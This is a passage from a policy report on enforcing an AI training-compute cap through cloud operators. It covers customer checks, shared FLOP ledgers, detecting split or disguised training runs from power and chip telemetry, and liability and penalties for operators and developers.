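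The operator can measure use in chip-hours, which it already records for billing. H100s running at half their peak speed take about 556,000 chip-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. Egan and Heim propose that operators set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, here 278,000 and 444,000 chip-hours. The operator would cut off access for any customer who reached the threshold without completing the KYC process.

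Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more. They also expected the largest customers to be negotiating already with sales staff over contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These expectations were reasonable at the scale of GPT-4 but are much less so under MIRI's limits. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at the cap costs about $1.1 million, and a small company could pay for the smallest run that needs approval with a credit card. Operators would have to check many more customers, most of whom would be doing routine work.

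Warnings at fixed percentages also give little notice when a run is fast. A customer with 10,000 H100s goes from the 80% warning to the cap in about 11 hours. An official might be asleep for most of that time, so the operator's software has to stop the job automatically.

### What operators can and cannot see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give companies that provide computing four roles:

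- **Securer:** The operator protects customers' models and code from theft. Current measures can stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government.
- **Record keeper:** It keeps data on customers and their use of the chips, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- **Verifier:** It actively checks who the customer is and whether the job matches the customer's description.
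- **Enforcer:** It withholds chips from customers who break the rules, or until a developer proves that it has the necessary approval.

Heim and colleagues keep the last two roles separate. An operator might have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that isn't in its own records. A violation it discovers might also lead to a fine without the customer losing access.

To find out what information operators already have, they interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones.

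| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who ordered the job |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, from billing; very hard for customers to alter | The most FLOP the job could have used |
| Electricity use, traffic between servers | Yes, from maintenance | Which servers are working together |
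| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some operators | A closer FLOP estimate and signs of training |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the customer is building |

Without the information in the last row, an operator can establish that a customer used 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but not whether the computation went into one model or ten, whether a job started from scratch or continued training an earlier model, or whether the method is on MIRI's approved list. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) adds that operators would probably have to take customers' word for how they test their models for safety and whether hackers have ever broken into their systems.

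Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for operators to routinely read customers' code and data. Under the treaty draft, operators wouldn't need to, because the supervising authority reads the code before approving a run. The operator only has to confirm that the job running in its datacenter is the one the authority approved.

Confidential computing might eventually make that confirmation reliable. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that can prove facts about a program without exposing the program. A customer could use this mode to show that it was running the approved code. Researchers have done some work on applying this to training, but Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated the techniques in commercial use.

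### The workload check, step by step

The following procedure combines these proposals with MIRI's limits. The translation company has approval for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and goes to a licensed facility to carry it out.

1. **Declared purpose.** The company identifies itself and the people who control it. It states that the job is training and gives the expected FLOP.
2. **Chip-hours booked.** It asks for 1,000 H100s for 278 hours, or 278,000 chip-hours. The operator calculates that this is enough for the declared run at half of peak speed, with little left over.
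3. **Match with the approval.** The operator asks the authority to confirm the permit, then compares the company, chips, dates and FLOP with the booking. It refuses any declared training job above 10^22 FLOP that has no permit.
4. **Running total.** As the job runs, the operator adds its FLOP to the permit's total and to a second total for everything under the same beneficial owner.
5. **Warnings.** The permit's total reaches 50% on the sixth day and 80% on the tenth. Each time, the operator checks that the job still looks like the one the company described.
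6. **Stop and report.** The software halts the job at the approved figure, plus any margin in the permit. The operator sends the final count to the authority.

Refusal is appropriate when the operator's records show a violation, such as a missing permit or an exhausted allowance. If a customer says it is running a finished model but its chip activity looks like training, the operator can only suspect a violation, because automatic classifiers still make mistakes. Cutting off the chips immediately might shut down a hospital's software. The operator should instead report the case and ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does with an odd payment. Heim and colleagues also suggest milder measures, such as reducing the number of chips or slowing access until the customer has the right approval.

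The owner's total needs similar caution. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as training it, because engineers run experiments along the way. The translation company might therefore use a total of 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP without any single run exceeding the cap. Inference for its customers could take far more. A high total is a reason to ask questions, but an automatic cut-off at 10^24 FLOP would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

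The authority also has to decide whose jobs to add together. If it used the banks' 25% test and an investment fund had a 30% stake in each of ten AI companies, all ten companies' jobs would be added together, although the companies might be rivals. Adding up jobs by who controls the customer would be more accurate. The 25% test would still be useful for disclosure, because the authority could use it to see where control might be hidden.

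Resellers need a separate rule, because a company that rents 5,000 chips and sublets them to 200 customers looks like a single customer to the operator. The reseller should have to give the operator its customers' identities and usage, or carry out the checks itself under the same penalties as an operator.

### Splitting

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers divide a large sum into smaller deposits. Congress made this a crime, even if the money is legal. Developers could similarly divide a training run among accounts, providers or periods so that each part stays under a limit. They might run the parts one after another, each continuing from the last, or at the same time on separate clusters that exchange updates.

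Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers can detect this with mostly existing records. Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run.
- Providers can record each job's size, speed and data traffic without reading the customer's code.
- Providers verify their customers' identities.
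- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

Their method first looks for individual jobs that could be part of a training run. It flags a job if its total operations, its speed or the traffic between its servers is above a set level. The level for total operations is deliberately low because someone might be combining many small jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging jobs from 10^24.

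The method then adds up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector investigates. The speed test can catch a run split into several jobs before its total reaches the threshold.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer who disguises a job can add activity to it but can't remove the computation that training needs, so the total computation across all parts of the job stays high. They concede one failure case, in which the parts train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Developers might train several specialized models separately and combine them at the end. Nobody had shown that this works for the largest models, and they recommend that governments watch for progress.

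The reasoning is persuasive for runs done one after another, where only the total matters. But Seferis and Fist's analysis is theoretical. They did not test the method on a cloud provider's records, so they report no rate of missed runs or false alarms.

Seferis and Fist also had much larger runs in mind than MIRI does. They would set the speed alarm so that anyone below it would need at least three or four years to finish a prohibited run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a period of three years, the alarm would flag customers who use about 2,100 H100s at once. For MIRI's cap, it would flag customers who use about 21, which fit in three servers. Seferis and Fist consider false alarms tolerable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. That reason is weaker under MIRI's cap, since a great many companies can pay for three servers.

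The assumption of fewer than ten providers also fails at that scale. Licensing would make up for some of this, because if every cluster above 16 H100s has to be in a licensed facility, the authority has a list of all the operators that must report, even if there are hundreds.

### Three providers and one ledger

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 50% more than the cap allows. It owns three subsidiaries with different names. Each gets approval to train what it describes as a separate model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and each rents 1,000 H100s from a different operator. In fact, the three jobs train the same model in sequence.

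| Record | Days | FLOP | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 1–12 | 5 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Operator B | 12–24 | 5 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Operator C | 24–35 | 5 × 10^23 | 50% |
| Shared ledger | 1–35 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 150% |

All three operators properly verify the customer, match the job to a valid permit and stop it at the approved figure, so none has a reason to report anything. Only someone who knows that the subsidiaries have the same owner and adds up their jobs can see the problem. A shared ledger would issue its 80% warning on the 19th day, during the second job and before the third began.

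Training three separate models of this size is legal under a per-run cap, so the warning doesn't prove a violation. But inspectors would know which files to compare. The treaty draft entitles the authority to copies of the models, so the authority could check whether the second job started with the parameters the first one produced.

An authority that recorded who controls each applicant might notice the connection when it issued the permits. But if the three jobs were 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, all of them would be below the approval threshold, and the authority would have no applications to compare. The ledger would be the only record that the jobs total 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

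The ledger has to be up to date because a customer running 10,000 H100s at half speed can add 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a day and 1.3 × 10^25 in a month. Daily reports would let inspectors intervene in most divided runs, while monthly reports would mainly help them reconstruct what had happened.

Operators may be reluctant to keep such a ledger among themselves because it would show them how much computing their rivals sell and to whom. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may also restrict sharing this information. They cite a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and they recommend similar guidance for computing or a law that protects the operators. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could also help, since it lets two companies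 find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

Having the supervising authority keep the ledger would be simpler. Each operator would report only its own jobs, and none would see another's. Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by codes instead of legal names, which would limit the damage from a leak. But the authority would have to issue the codes, because if the three operators each made up their own, the three subsidiaries would get unrelated codes.

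The ledger also depends on accurate ownership records. In January 2024, a federal requirement for companies to disclose their beneficial owners took effect, which Egan and Heim hoped would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so operators would have to collect much of this information themselves, and customers could lie to them.

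Ansari likewise identifies coordination among providers as the main difficulty. Billing records can be used now, and KYC checks are feasible in the near term at any single provider, but neither reveals what a customer does at other providers.

### American rules on cloud customers

The Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing on 29 January 2024. They would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model. According to Allison and Triolo, each report would have covered the expected computing power, the start and finish dates, the model and the customer's cybersecurity. The department could have ordered a provider to close the account of a customer involved in hacking,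 or to refuse to open one.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the proposal was based on two executive orders, one on malicious hacking that President Trump signed in January 2021 and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. Commerce had aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but it has apparently never issued a final version.

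The U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 would have required sellers of AI chips, as well as cloud providers, to run KYC checks. They would have had to collect at least the customer's name, internet address and beneficial ownership, and where the customer would use the product. The standards would also have covered privacy, how to retain the information, and how to identify and report customers or transactions that might endanger national security. A company that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million a day.

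These checks applied only to "foreign persons". The bill counted anyone in the United States and any company organized under American law as a US person, so a foreign developer's American subsidiary would have been exempt. The list also did not include the size or purpose of a job.

Under a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a datacenter providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Commerce had previously held, since 2009, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally use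 chips in other countries that they weren't allowed to buy.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked datacenters count together, and those already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence. Datacenters will need to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is a large part of KYC. But the limit is on capacity, whatever the customer uses it for, so a datacenter may need a licence to serve a Chinese company that only wants to run a chatbot. A French company can train a model of any size without triggering the rule.

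| Rule or proposal | Customers covered | What it measures about the job | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Foreign | Details of large training runs | Apparently never finalized |
| S. 5616 | Foreign | Nothing | Lapsed |
| Commerce rule, 2026 | Based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau or embargoed countries | Computing capacity | In force |
| Egan and Heim | All near or above a threshold | Total FLOP and general purpose | Proposal |

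Checking only foreign customers makes sense for export controls, which are meant to keep technology from particular countries, but it doesn't suit a cap on training, which would apply to American companies too. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic developers of frontier models. The government could then use the operators' records to confirm what those developers report to it.

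Other governments may object if their companies' training plans go to Washington. French AI experts warned President Macron that the 2024 proposal threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another, while cloud providers only confirm that a report exists. That would keep most trade secrets in their own countries. But the governments would also have to share each owner's FLOP totals to catch a run divided among providers in three countries.

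## Detecting training from power and chip readings

Approvals and FLOP totals are of limited use if a customer declares a training run as inference, as in the translation company's secret run. The operator's wider customer checks therefore need a way to recognize training without reading anyone's code. Researchers tested several methods in 2026, all of which rely on differences in how a chip behaves during training and inference.

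### How training differs from inference

Inference consists of forward passes, in which the chip runs an input through the model to get an output. Training adds a backward pass to each forward pass. The backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore needs about three times as much computation and energy as inference on the same amount of text.

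The chip then updates the parameters. This step mostly moves data to and from memory and involves little arithmetic, so power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update made training particularly easy to recognize.

The power use of a large training cluster also rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results before the next step. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes hardware for smoothing these swings, reports that some large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. The swings can be visible far outside the building. The Virginia utility Dominion found a cycle of about 2.5 seconds in a year of grid records and at first mistook it for a stability problem, but it came from datacenter workloads, according to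 *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026).

A busy chatbot service has no such regular beat, because requests of different lengths arrive at irregular times. But at any given moment, some of its work looks like training. Reading a long prompt, for instance, keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy much as training does. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 setups that involved no training, and 35% fell within training's range. A monitor therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

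Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that when researchers trained the open model Olmo 3 this way, the chips generating the model's attempts at tasks drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they were waiting for new attempts. The generating chips were running inference as part of a training run.

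### Three places to measure

The easiest readings to collect come from the chip itself. NVIDIA's chips already report their power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic, and how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a classifier to tell training from everything else in 30-second stretches, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest.

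Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, refitting it after each round. It caught every disguise once it had been fitted to examples of that kind. On kinds it had not been fitted to, its accuracy averaged 92%, but it was 87% and 43% (the lowest for any kind) on the two they had designed with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and they detected at least 99.6% of it.

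Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy stayed above 92% when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

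Another 680 recordings captured disguised training. When the classifier had examples of the other disguises but not the one being tested, it caught at least 99% of three kinds and 48–88% of the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip during the parameter update raised the last figure to at least 98%.

A meter on a building's power supply could cover thousands of chips at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in this kind of signal. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search at one fixed frequency soon loses it. Using a technique developed for passive sonar, their method divides a five-minute recording into short slices, measures which frequencies are strong in each, and looks for a strong frequency that shifts only gradually between slices. At a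 false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

These results come from simulated data because datacenter owners rarely publish detailed power records. The simulated training follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and uses values from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to create the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The inference part is the weaker half of the simulation, and the false-alarm rate depends on it.

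Power meters are also more useful for monitoring declared sites than for finding secret ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, as much as many other industrial users, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the size of the load alone isn't enough to identify AI work.

### What it costs to hide

Disguising a run makes it slower or less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At those rates, the translation company's 11.6-day run would take between 16 and 38 days.

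Kimpson and colleagues tested their building-level method against eight ways of disguising training, and only one hid it in a large share of the recordings. The strongest version of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of them, but the model then needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Another version hid less and needed 267% more. They measured this extra computation on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

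Rahman and Tajdari argue that such costs make disguise uneconomic at frontier scale, but the argument is much weaker under MIRI's low cap. With 93% more computation, the cost of a run at the cap would rise from about $1.1 million to $2.1 million. Governments and many companies could easily pay the difference. However, the extra chip-hours would still appear on the bill and would set off the operator's usage warnings sooner.

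### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a cloud company uses a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.06% to check 10,000 ordinary jobs once each. It gets about 306 false alarms. If there are also ten hidden training runs and the classifier catches them all, only 10 of the 316 alarms, or about 3%, are real. Most alarms are false even though the classifier is accurate, because ordinary jobs outnumber hidden runs by a thousand to one. An inspector who spent half a day on each alarm would need 158 working days to check them all.

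Checking each job only once is also unrealistic. Rahman and Tajdari's figure is for 30-second stretches, and an hour contains 120 of them. If the company raised an alarm for every flagged stretch, the average honest job would cause three or four false alarms an hour.

Longer observation helps if the company combines the evidence instead of reacting to each reading. Kimpson and colleagues score each five-minute recording by how unusual it would be at an honest site. They multiply the scores and raise an alarm only when the running product exceeds 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at an honest site below 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the test raised three false alarms. It caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

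Even with more time, the test would probably never have caught 25 of the 200 best-hidden runs, because they produced so little evidence. The 0.1% limit also assumes that errors in successive recordings are unrelated, but a non-training job that resembles training may do so all day. Kimpson and colleagues give large batches of offline inference as a possible example.

A second sensor could remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first's. If each sensor had a false alarm rate of 3.06%, both would give a false alarm on only about nine of the 10,000 jobs.

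| Method | False alarms per 10,000 honest jobs | Hidden runs caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 306 | 9.9 | 3% |
| One check, hardest disguise | 306 | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| Two unrelated sensors that must agree | 9 | 9.8 | 51% |
| A day of building-level monitoring, best disguise (simulated) | 10 | 8.7 | 47% |

The third row is optimistic because two sensors that both measure power will tend to misclassify the same jobs. It would be better to pair power with something different, such as the traffic between chips. Requiring both sensors to flag a job also makes it easier for a skilled cheat to escape detection. If each sensor independently catches 43% of the hardest disguises, both will flag only 18%.

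Rahman and Tajdari found some evidence that different sensors can complement each other. They measured a desktop computer's power both at the wall socket and inside its AI chip. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180–230 watts under several of the disguises, an increase that the chip's own readings could not show.

The company can also ignore alarms for jobs well below 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's approval requirement begins, unless the same owner is running many others. H100s at half their peak speed need about 5,600 chip-hours to reach that threshold.

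### Whose readings can an inspector trust?

Rahman and Tajdari's results assume the chip's readings are genuine. This assumption is reasonable when a cloud operator monitors a customer, because the customer controls only the software in its rented machines and the operator can read the chips directly. The operator could start monitoring with the hardware it already has.

An outside inspector can't make the same assumption, because the operator's own software collects the readings and an operator hiding a run might falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say the inspector would need chips that prevent tampering with the readings, a cryptographic signature on each reading, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved version. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores what timing and memory tests can reveal when neither the computer nor the chip is trustworthy.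 The tests give statistical signs that a chip is busy and could supplement better safeguards.

An inspector who owns the sensor does not have to rely on the chip. Both Gargiulo and Kulp's probe and the building meter make this possible if the inspector can install and protect the device. Gargiulo and Kulp think a probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring.

| Sensor | Cloud operator monitoring a customer | Inspector who distrusts the operator | Largest test |
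|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | Possible with existing chips | Needs tamper-proof readings | 8 chips |
| Probe on the chip's power cables | Possible, but chip readings are cheaper | Possible if the inspector controls the probe | 1 chip |
| Meter on the building's supply | Combines all customers' power | Possible if the inspector controls the meter | Simulation |

Inspectors with access to the site could also record a chip's power during the work the operator has declared and raise an alarm whenever the chip does anything else. This is a narrower task than deciding whether the chip is training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training. It raised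 one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was in use for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Nobody yet knows how often the monitor would interrupt a busy service.

The method also depends on the original recordings. If they include undeclared training, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they start themselves. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The method would suit a facility that runs a few declared models, but it would be much harder to use at a public cloud, where thousands of customers keep changing what they run.

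Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to change the job.

### Power is a poor measure of FLOP

A correct alarm shows only that training is happening, and the customer may be doing a small amount of legal fine-tuning. To tell whether a run has broken the cap, the inspector also needs to know how much computation it involves.

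Power gives only a rough answer, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found a 25-fold range on one NVIDIA A100. Even if the inspector knew the number format of the declared work, an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the chip's full capacity, and they could rule out only amounts above 116%. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.)

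The upper limit on hidden computation could be reduced to 5.9% only under several further conditions, such as rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware. Some of the necessary measurements are not yet possible in practice. If the same figure applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden computation could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Chip-hours are a better basis for enforcing the cap because they at least give the maximum computation the flagged job could have done.

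### Full-size datacenters

None of these researchers has tested a detector on a frontier-scale facility. In some ways training should be easier to detect at a large site, because power drops most during communication pauses when many chips work together. On a single A100, the rhythm of training changes power by only about 0.4%. But in Kimpson and colleagues' simulated datacenter, the main run normally took 90% of the AI power, which resembles a site dedicated to one developer more than a cloud datacenter shared by hundreds of customers.

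Real datacenters also have good reasons to smooth out the rhythm. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) warns that large power swings can damage the grid if they match its critical frequencies. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the utility Southern Company now limits how much a site's power can vary at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, and training's usual rhythm falls within that range. *Managing Risks from Large Digital Loads* (2025) reports that some very large datacenters already use batteries for smoothing. An honest operator following the grid's rules could therefore remove the signal inspectors look for. Inspectors could respond by placing their meter between the battery and the chips, which is another reason to agree on access before a site is built.

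The tests also leave out some important kinds of training. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp included reinforcement learning in their training runs. The building-level method relies on chips working in sync, so it may miss training in which they rarely synchronize. All the measurements come from NVIDIA chips, although Google and Amazon also train models on their own chips.

These methods also haven't been tested against a government determined to defeat them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a state's workloads from power readings alone, and easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. They were more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside connection just large enough to carry text to and from users. It could serve a chatbot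 but could not efficiently join a larger training run that exchanged updates after every step. Training methods that need less communication weaken this safeguard, so inspectors would have to set the limit much closer to what the chatbot needs.

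## Who is liable when an unapproved run takes place

Detecting an illegal run achieves little unless someone faces a penalty. Take the translation company that booked chips for inference and secretly trained a new model. Suppose an investment fund owns the chips and leases them to the operator of a licensed facility, and the company rents them through a reseller.

The company that trained the model is the obvious party to hold liable, because it chose to do the run and gets the model. Its managers might be personally liable too, since otherwise shareholders pay for a decision the managers made.

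A reseller that didn't pass on its customer's details should be liable as if it were the operator. The fund that owns the chips is much less directly involved in the run. It should have to keep its chips on the register and lease them only to licensed operators, but it has no practical way to monitor what those operators compute. The host state may have to answer to other governments under a treaty, separately from any fines or prison sentences.

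The datacenter operator's liability is the hardest to decide. The operator didn't order the run and may have known nothing about it, but it could have switched the chips off.

### Three standards for the operator

A law could hold the datacenter operator liable only if the operator knew about the illegal run. Under a negligence standard, the operator would be liable if it took less care than a reasonable operator would. Under strict liability, the operator would be liable for any illegal run on its chips, however careful it had been.

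An operator might follow every rule and still host an unapproved run because the company disguised its training well enough to evade the classifier. Or the classifier might flag the job every day for two weeks while the staff mute the alarms because the customer pays on time. In the worst case, an account manager helps the company label the job as inference and moves it to servers that nobody monitors.

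| Standard | Operator was deceived | Operator ignored warnings | Operator helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not liable | Liable only if staff understood the warnings or deliberately avoided the truth | Liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Under the knowledge standard, operators have an incentive not to look for unapproved runs. An operator that never installs a classifier has no alarms for a prosecutor to find. American courts partly address this by treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this to people who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator that mutes its alarms might meet that test, but one that never buys a classifier probably wouldn't.

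Liability for negligence gives operators a reason to check for unapproved runs, but a court has to decide how much checking is enough. Banks have decades of guidance on this, but cloud operators have almost none, and researchers published many of the detection methods only in 2026. The supervising authority would need to set out in writing what it expects operators to do.

Strict liability avoids arguments over whether an operator took enough care, and it leaves each operator to decide which precautions are worth the money. But it also makes a deceived operator pay for a run it could not have prevented. And it discourages operators from reporting illegal runs they discover, because the authority can use the report as evidence to fine them.

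### When it makes sense to penalize a gatekeeper

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) sets out the standard legal theory for such cases. A gatekeeper is a private party that can disrupt someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Cloud operators already have some duties of this kind. Heim and colleagues point to laws that require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

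Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability is likely to work only under four conditions, and cloud operators meet some of them better than others.

The misconduct must be serious, and it must be something that practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. Supporters of a training cap can easily accept this. The developer might be a subsidiary with no assets to seize, or might expect the model to be worth more than any fine.

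Holding the datacenter operator liable as a gatekeeper also makes sense only if the operator would otherwise have too little reason to refuse an illegal run. An operator earns the same rent from an illegal run as from a legal one. A large cloud company might worry about its reputation, but few banks complied with the American reporting rules before regulators began to enforce them, even though banks also had reputations to protect.

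Kraakman's next condition is that the gatekeeper can reliably stop the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer would prefer to go elsewhere. An operator can halt a job within seconds, but in today's market the developer could take it to a competitor. Under licensing, every covered cluster would have the same duty. To run the job without approval, the developer would have to use small unlicensed clusters, a datacenter abroad or one of its own.

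Finally, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Whether it can depends on the violation. Checking a permit and stopping a job at its approved limit should be cheap. Recognizing disguised training costs more, and no operator can alone detect a run split across several operators.

Meeting these conditions still doesn't prove that a government should adopt gatekeeper liability. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets a harder test, requiring penalties on gatekeepers and wrongdoers together to deter more cost-effectively than alternatives such as heavier penalties on the wrongdoers alone. That is difficult to show even in finance, where regulators have long experience, and there is no experience with licensed datacenters.

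Some violations are harder for an operator to detect than others, which suggests using different standards of liability. An operator that hosts a declared training job without a permit, or lets one run past its approved total, could be strictly liable because it had the information it needed to spot the violation. Negligence is a fairer standard for disguised or divided runs. Prison should require proof that a particular person knew about the violation or consciously ignored a serious risk of one.

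### When a breach pays

A simple condition describes when a company that cares only about money would break the rules:

> gain from the breach > chance of detection × penalty

S. 5616, the lapsed Senate bill, would have set a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill did not cap training, so applying its fine to an illegal run is hypothetical. A 60-day violation would carry a maximum fine of $60 million, and if the authority had a 50% chance of detecting it, the expected fine would be at most $30 million.

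The expected fine is only about 5% of the cost of renting chips for a frontier run. The largest runs so far used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes H100s at half their peak speed about 278 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $556 million, before salaries and failed experiments. This estimate is rough because developers rarely disclose their costs and newer chips do the same work for less money. A developer that expected the model to earn $600 million would still expect a profit after paying for the chips and the expected fine.

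A higher fine helps, but it must be much higher if detection is unlikely. To cancel a gain of $500 million, the fine must be $1 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and $5 billion if it is 10%. Few companies could pay $5 billion, and a shell company could not pay either amount.

Taking away the model is more effective. If the authority deletes the model whenever it detects the run, the developer earns nothing in those cases but has still paid for the chips. The condition becomes:

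> value of the model × chance of escaping detection > cost of the run + chance of detection × penalty

With the same figures, the breach is profitable only if the model is worth more than $1.17 billion, compared with $586 million without deletion. The fine accounts for only $60 million of the higher figure, and the risk of losing the model accounts for the rest. However, deletion fails if the developer has hidden a copy.

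A daily fine that covers only the days of training also falls more heavily on developers with fewer chips. A developer with 1,000 H100s passes MIRI's cap on the 24th day and owes $24 million, while one with 100,000 H100s passes it in under six hours and owes $1 million. The fine should therefore continue after training ends, until the developer surrenders the model.

The operator weighs a fine differently from the developer because it gets the rent and not the model. For a run at MIRI's cap, the rent is about $1.1 million, so an expected fine of $30 million would far exceed anything the operator could earn. A fine too small to stop an ambitious developer could still persuade its operator to refuse. This is a good argument for gatekeeper liability under a low cap, but it weakens for a $556 million run. If the operator keeps a fifth of that rent as profit, it earns $111 million and can afford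 the fine too.

### Penalties in existing laws and bills

None of the AI laws and bills discussed so far would clearly punish a datacenter operator for a customer's unapproved training run. Most direct their penalties at developers.

Under S. 5616, anyone who knowingly deployed a model after the new federal office had prohibited its release could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The prison term did not apply to training. A daily fine would have covered anyone who failed to comply with a duty in the bill, including an operator that failed to report a large datacenter or to check foreign customers. An operator that met both duties could have hosted a run of any size.

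The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, but places its duties on developers.

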